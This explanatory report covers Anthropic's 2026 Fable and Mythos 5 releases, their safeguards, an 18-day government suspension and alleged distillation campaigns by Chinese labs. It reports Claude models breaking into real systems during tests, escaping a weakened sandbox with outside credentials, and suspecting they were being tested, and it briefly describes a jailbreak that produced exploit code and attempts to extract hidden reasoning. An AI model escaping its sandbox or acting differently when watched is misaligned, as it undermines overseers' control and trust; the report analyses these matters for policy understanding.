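The cautious safeguards also interrupted ordinary users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. An app with 10,000 sessions a day could still have had several hundred interruptions, and an app for biologists could have had far more, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company said it had prioritized coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner.

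### The 18-day suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government made Anthropic withdraw both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

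Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. His API access ended at 9:59 p.m., when he began receiving a "not found" error with an instruction to use Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026). Developers had only a few hours' warning, and an app with no backup model would have stopped working. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

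The order also raised a longer-term problem for companies that build on these models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. Most apps have no other reason to collect this information.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude and was a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

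If Anthropic's tests are right, this finding gave attackers nothing new. The tests don't show that the technique would have failed on harder targets, and Anthropic had a strong interest in describing the problem as minor. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so we can't tell whether officials had other evidence.

Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the old ones had justified an emergency order.

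Anthropic also had to negotiate the models' return. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and API the next day, while customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

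Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process. It argued that if every lab had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That is probably true, since no lab claims to have a model that can't be jailbroken.

Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under their draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, because Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

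### Fewer blocks and more ways to apply

Anthropic kept the same arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. At first, only a small set of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic later let security teams apply for access through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered less capable models. Life scientists have a separate programme.

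With version 5.2 in November, Anthropic focused on reducing unnecessary blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

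Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without passing verification. The product scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, so a company can have the model inspect its software without getting an API key that would let staff send it any request.

Anthropic has relaxed the storage rule slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will run automated safety checks on requests and answers stored on the customer's infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program, who have the fewest restrictions on hacking, can keep zero data retention for Mythos 5.2 if they already have it.

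### Unequal access and self-assessment

Glasswing gave large technology companies a head start over nearly everyone else. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry" when only 200 organisations have it. He welcomed Fable 5 because everyone could use it on their own code, but he also thought Anthropic wanted to be first to market.

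His hopes for Fable 5 were too high, because at launch its classifiers blocked even ambiguous security work, such as looking for flaws, and sent it to Opus 4.8. A small company outside Glasswing therefore got a better general model but not the defenders' tool. Anthropic has responded by widening access in stages, first to organisations in more than 15 countries and then to anyone who passes verification. Foreign partners still had reason to worry after June, when the government let some American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 first.

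Others doubted that the safeguards could have improved so quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. Anthropic answered that it had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on the problem. This makes rapid progress more believable, but it also suggests that the company was eager to release the model.

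A more basic objection is that Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own model has passed. In the CB-2 decision, the evidence was mixed, so the outcome depended heavily on Anthropic's judgement at a time when it had a product waiting to be released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of the labs' system cards, made a similar complaint about a different threshold. In a heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about whether its models can automate AI research.

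Outside testers supplied evidence for the release decision, but Anthropic made the decision itself, before the UK institute had finished testing. METR's tests in June supported Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for automating research. The system card includes the UK institute's awkward findings in the institute's own words.

Later events also cast doubt on one of the June assessments, in which Anthropic had rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as very low. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real computer systems during tests. It planned to work with METR on an independent review. The classifiers that made Fable 5 fit for release might not have helped, because they screen for dangerous requests from users.

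Anthropic has since tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This looks like a large improvement, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

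## Copying a model through its API

One of the classifiers that Anthropic added to Fable 5 is meant to detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The requests may be harmless in themselves, such as thousands of ordinary programming questions, but the lab is concerned about what the developer does with the answers.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at repairing software. It prepares a million programming problems and uses a program to send them to a stronger model through the API. The program saves the answers and discards code that doesn't run. The company then fine-tunes its model on the remaining answers, each paired with its problem, so that it answers new problems in a similar way to the stronger model.

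The company can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Neither method gives the company the stronger model's weights, so its imitation may do badly on work the examples didn't cover. According to ASIS International, White House official Michael Kratsios warned in an April 2026 memo that such products could appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

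An API makes copying a model practical because software can send requests all day and save the answers in a consistent format. At Fable 5.2's price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, plus the cost of the questions. An expert who wrote one answer every ten minutes would need about 83 working years to write that many.

The lab can stop the company from collecting more answers by closing its account, but the company keeps the answers it has saved and any model it has trained on them. If the company has published that model's weights, nobody can recall them.

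The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. The lab's classifiers and account checks stay on the lab's systems, and the copy learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals. A company that collects only coding answers will collect few refusals, though it could add its own safeguards.

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training examples contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives no figures or methods for this finding, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

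### The allegations against Chinese developers

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivalled some of the best American ones. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

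Anthropic followed on 23 February with a more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
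| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

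Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns. In June it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September it named seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. The periods overlap, so the figures can't be added.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly sent some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. One engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model reportedly exposed live credentials from several major Chinese companies this way.

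In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

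China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that the United States was using them to protect a monopoly, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry mostly defended distillation as a technique and did not answer the specific claims about fake accounts.

### What Anthropic observed and what it inferred

Anthropic can directly observe how many requests it received and whether several accounts shared a payment method or sent the same kinds of prompt in a coordinated pattern, as it says DeepSeek's did. But it has published only descriptions of its logs, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

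Labs infer who is behind the accounts. The inference is fairly strong where the metadata led to particular employees, and weaker where several companies used the same reseller. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Establishing what happened to the answers is even harder. Anthropic has better evidence for MiniMax than for most of the others, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers it passed to customers, so the number of exchanges may overstate the amount of training data.

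The least certain part is how much the Chinese models gained. The US agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This makes a large benefit plausible but doesn't show its size.

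The advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. This can't be true of the original R1, which DeepSeek released in early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Just Security argues that OpenAI's memo corroborates the pattern Anthropic described. The memo does strengthen the evidence, because OpenAI was reporting on its own platform. However, both labs have a stake in the matter, since they compete with DeepSeek and want the government to act.

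### Why a limit on each account can miss a campaign

Anthropic's February figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts work out to about 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted. If they took two months, the average account sent about 11 requests a day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning.

Later disclosures include dates, so it is possible to calculate daily averages.

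| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Daily average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, from the June letter | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Moonshot's relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |

If a lab allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, every average in the table would be under the limit. At that rate, 24,000 accounts could send 24 million requests a day, enough to finish the 16 million exchanges from February in 16 hours. A limit of five a day would have slowed Moonshot's relay slightly, but it would have made the API useless to nearly everyone else.

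These are averages, and some accounts probably sent far more than others. A per-account limit would restrict the busiest ones and force the operator to open more accounts, which costs money. But one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts are connected, and tries to attribute a whole network to one organisation before acting against it.

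Monitoring an API for distillation campaigns fails if the copier never contacts the lab. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. The original requests came from many people with different purposes, so they wouldn't look like a distillation campaign.

### The access rules that follow

**Hidden and summarised reasoning.** A model's working notes are valuable training material because they show how it reached an answer. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the notes, along with user experience and the option of monitoring them. The Chinese labs kept looking for ways to recover Claude's notes. One tried more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed,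 and then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation. These protections also leave honest developers with less information for finding out why an agent made a mistake.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted to use its more advanced models through the API. It asked for a government-issued document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said the checks were meant to reduce unsafe use. Anthropic can require identification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. It has also tightened checks on student, start-up and security research accounts, which fraudulent users had exploited most.

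These checks make a network of 24,000 accounts more expensive to create, but not impossible. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market whose suppliers forge identity documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit people to complete the check in person.

**Limits by country and ownership.** Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. Since September 2025, its rule has covered companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. A location check alone would miss such companies. It would also have missed most of the accounts that relayed Moonshot's requests, because they appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. To enforce an ownership rule, however, the lab has to find out who owns each customer. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a service reselling access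 to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

**Bans on training competitors.** Anthropic bans the use of Claude to build competing models, whether the rival is careful or reckless, so safety can't fully explain the ban. The ban doesn't bind someone who buys saved conversations from a reseller and has never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and authorities, and says some partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Sharing could reveal a campaign that is spread too thinly for any one company to notice. However, a developer wrongly flagged by one lab might lose access to several labs' models.

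| Measure | Public justification |
|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Both safety and commerce |
| Verification of organisations | Mainly safety |
| Limits by country and ownership | Safety, in the form of national security |
| Ban on training competitors | Mainly commerce, with safety as a further argument |
| Sharing signals | Both safety and commerce |

The US agencies also recommended that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This is riskier than blocking the suspects. A wrongly suspected developer who gets an error knows something is wrong and can appeal, but one who gets a slightly worse answer may build it into a product.

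Safeguards against misuse can also make a model harder to copy. Anthropic says the Chinese lab Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. If a lab keeps selling older models with weaker safeguards, competitors can therefore copy from them some of the abilities it protects in the new one.

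### Objections to the restrictions

Distillation is an ordinary technique, as Anthropic acknowledges, and labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. China's Commerce Ministry says American companies have also distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, Murati's company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data. The comparison is imperfect because many Chinese labs publish their weights, so an American company can use those models without opening fake accounts. The fraud is the strongest part of Anthropic's complaint because it would be wrong even if distillation were acceptable.

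The American labs also trained their models on other people's work, often without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out. Fortune notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Their own practice weakens the claim that training on someone else's output without consent is theft, though it doesn't excuse using stolen credit cards.

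Critics also say that the restrictions protect the leading companies. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian has ties to the Chinese industry, but American businesses also have an interest in cheaper rivals. In July, dozens of start-ups urged the Trump administration not to rush into strict curbs on foreign models. Anthropic argues that distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' rapid progress, and that this strengthens the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

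The checks burden people who don't intend to copy anything. Uren lists professors, students and hobbyists among the grey market's customers in China, where there is no legal commercial way to get Claude. Elsewhere, small developers may have to hand over identity documents, or may not have any that the lab accepts.

Legitimate research can resemble distillation. Someone measuring a model's reasoning may send thousands of similar questions, ask for step-by-step explanations and have the model grade answers against a fixed standard. Anthropic treats high volume, repetition and a narrow focus as warning signs. It appears not to have published how often its distillation classifiers block legitimate users.
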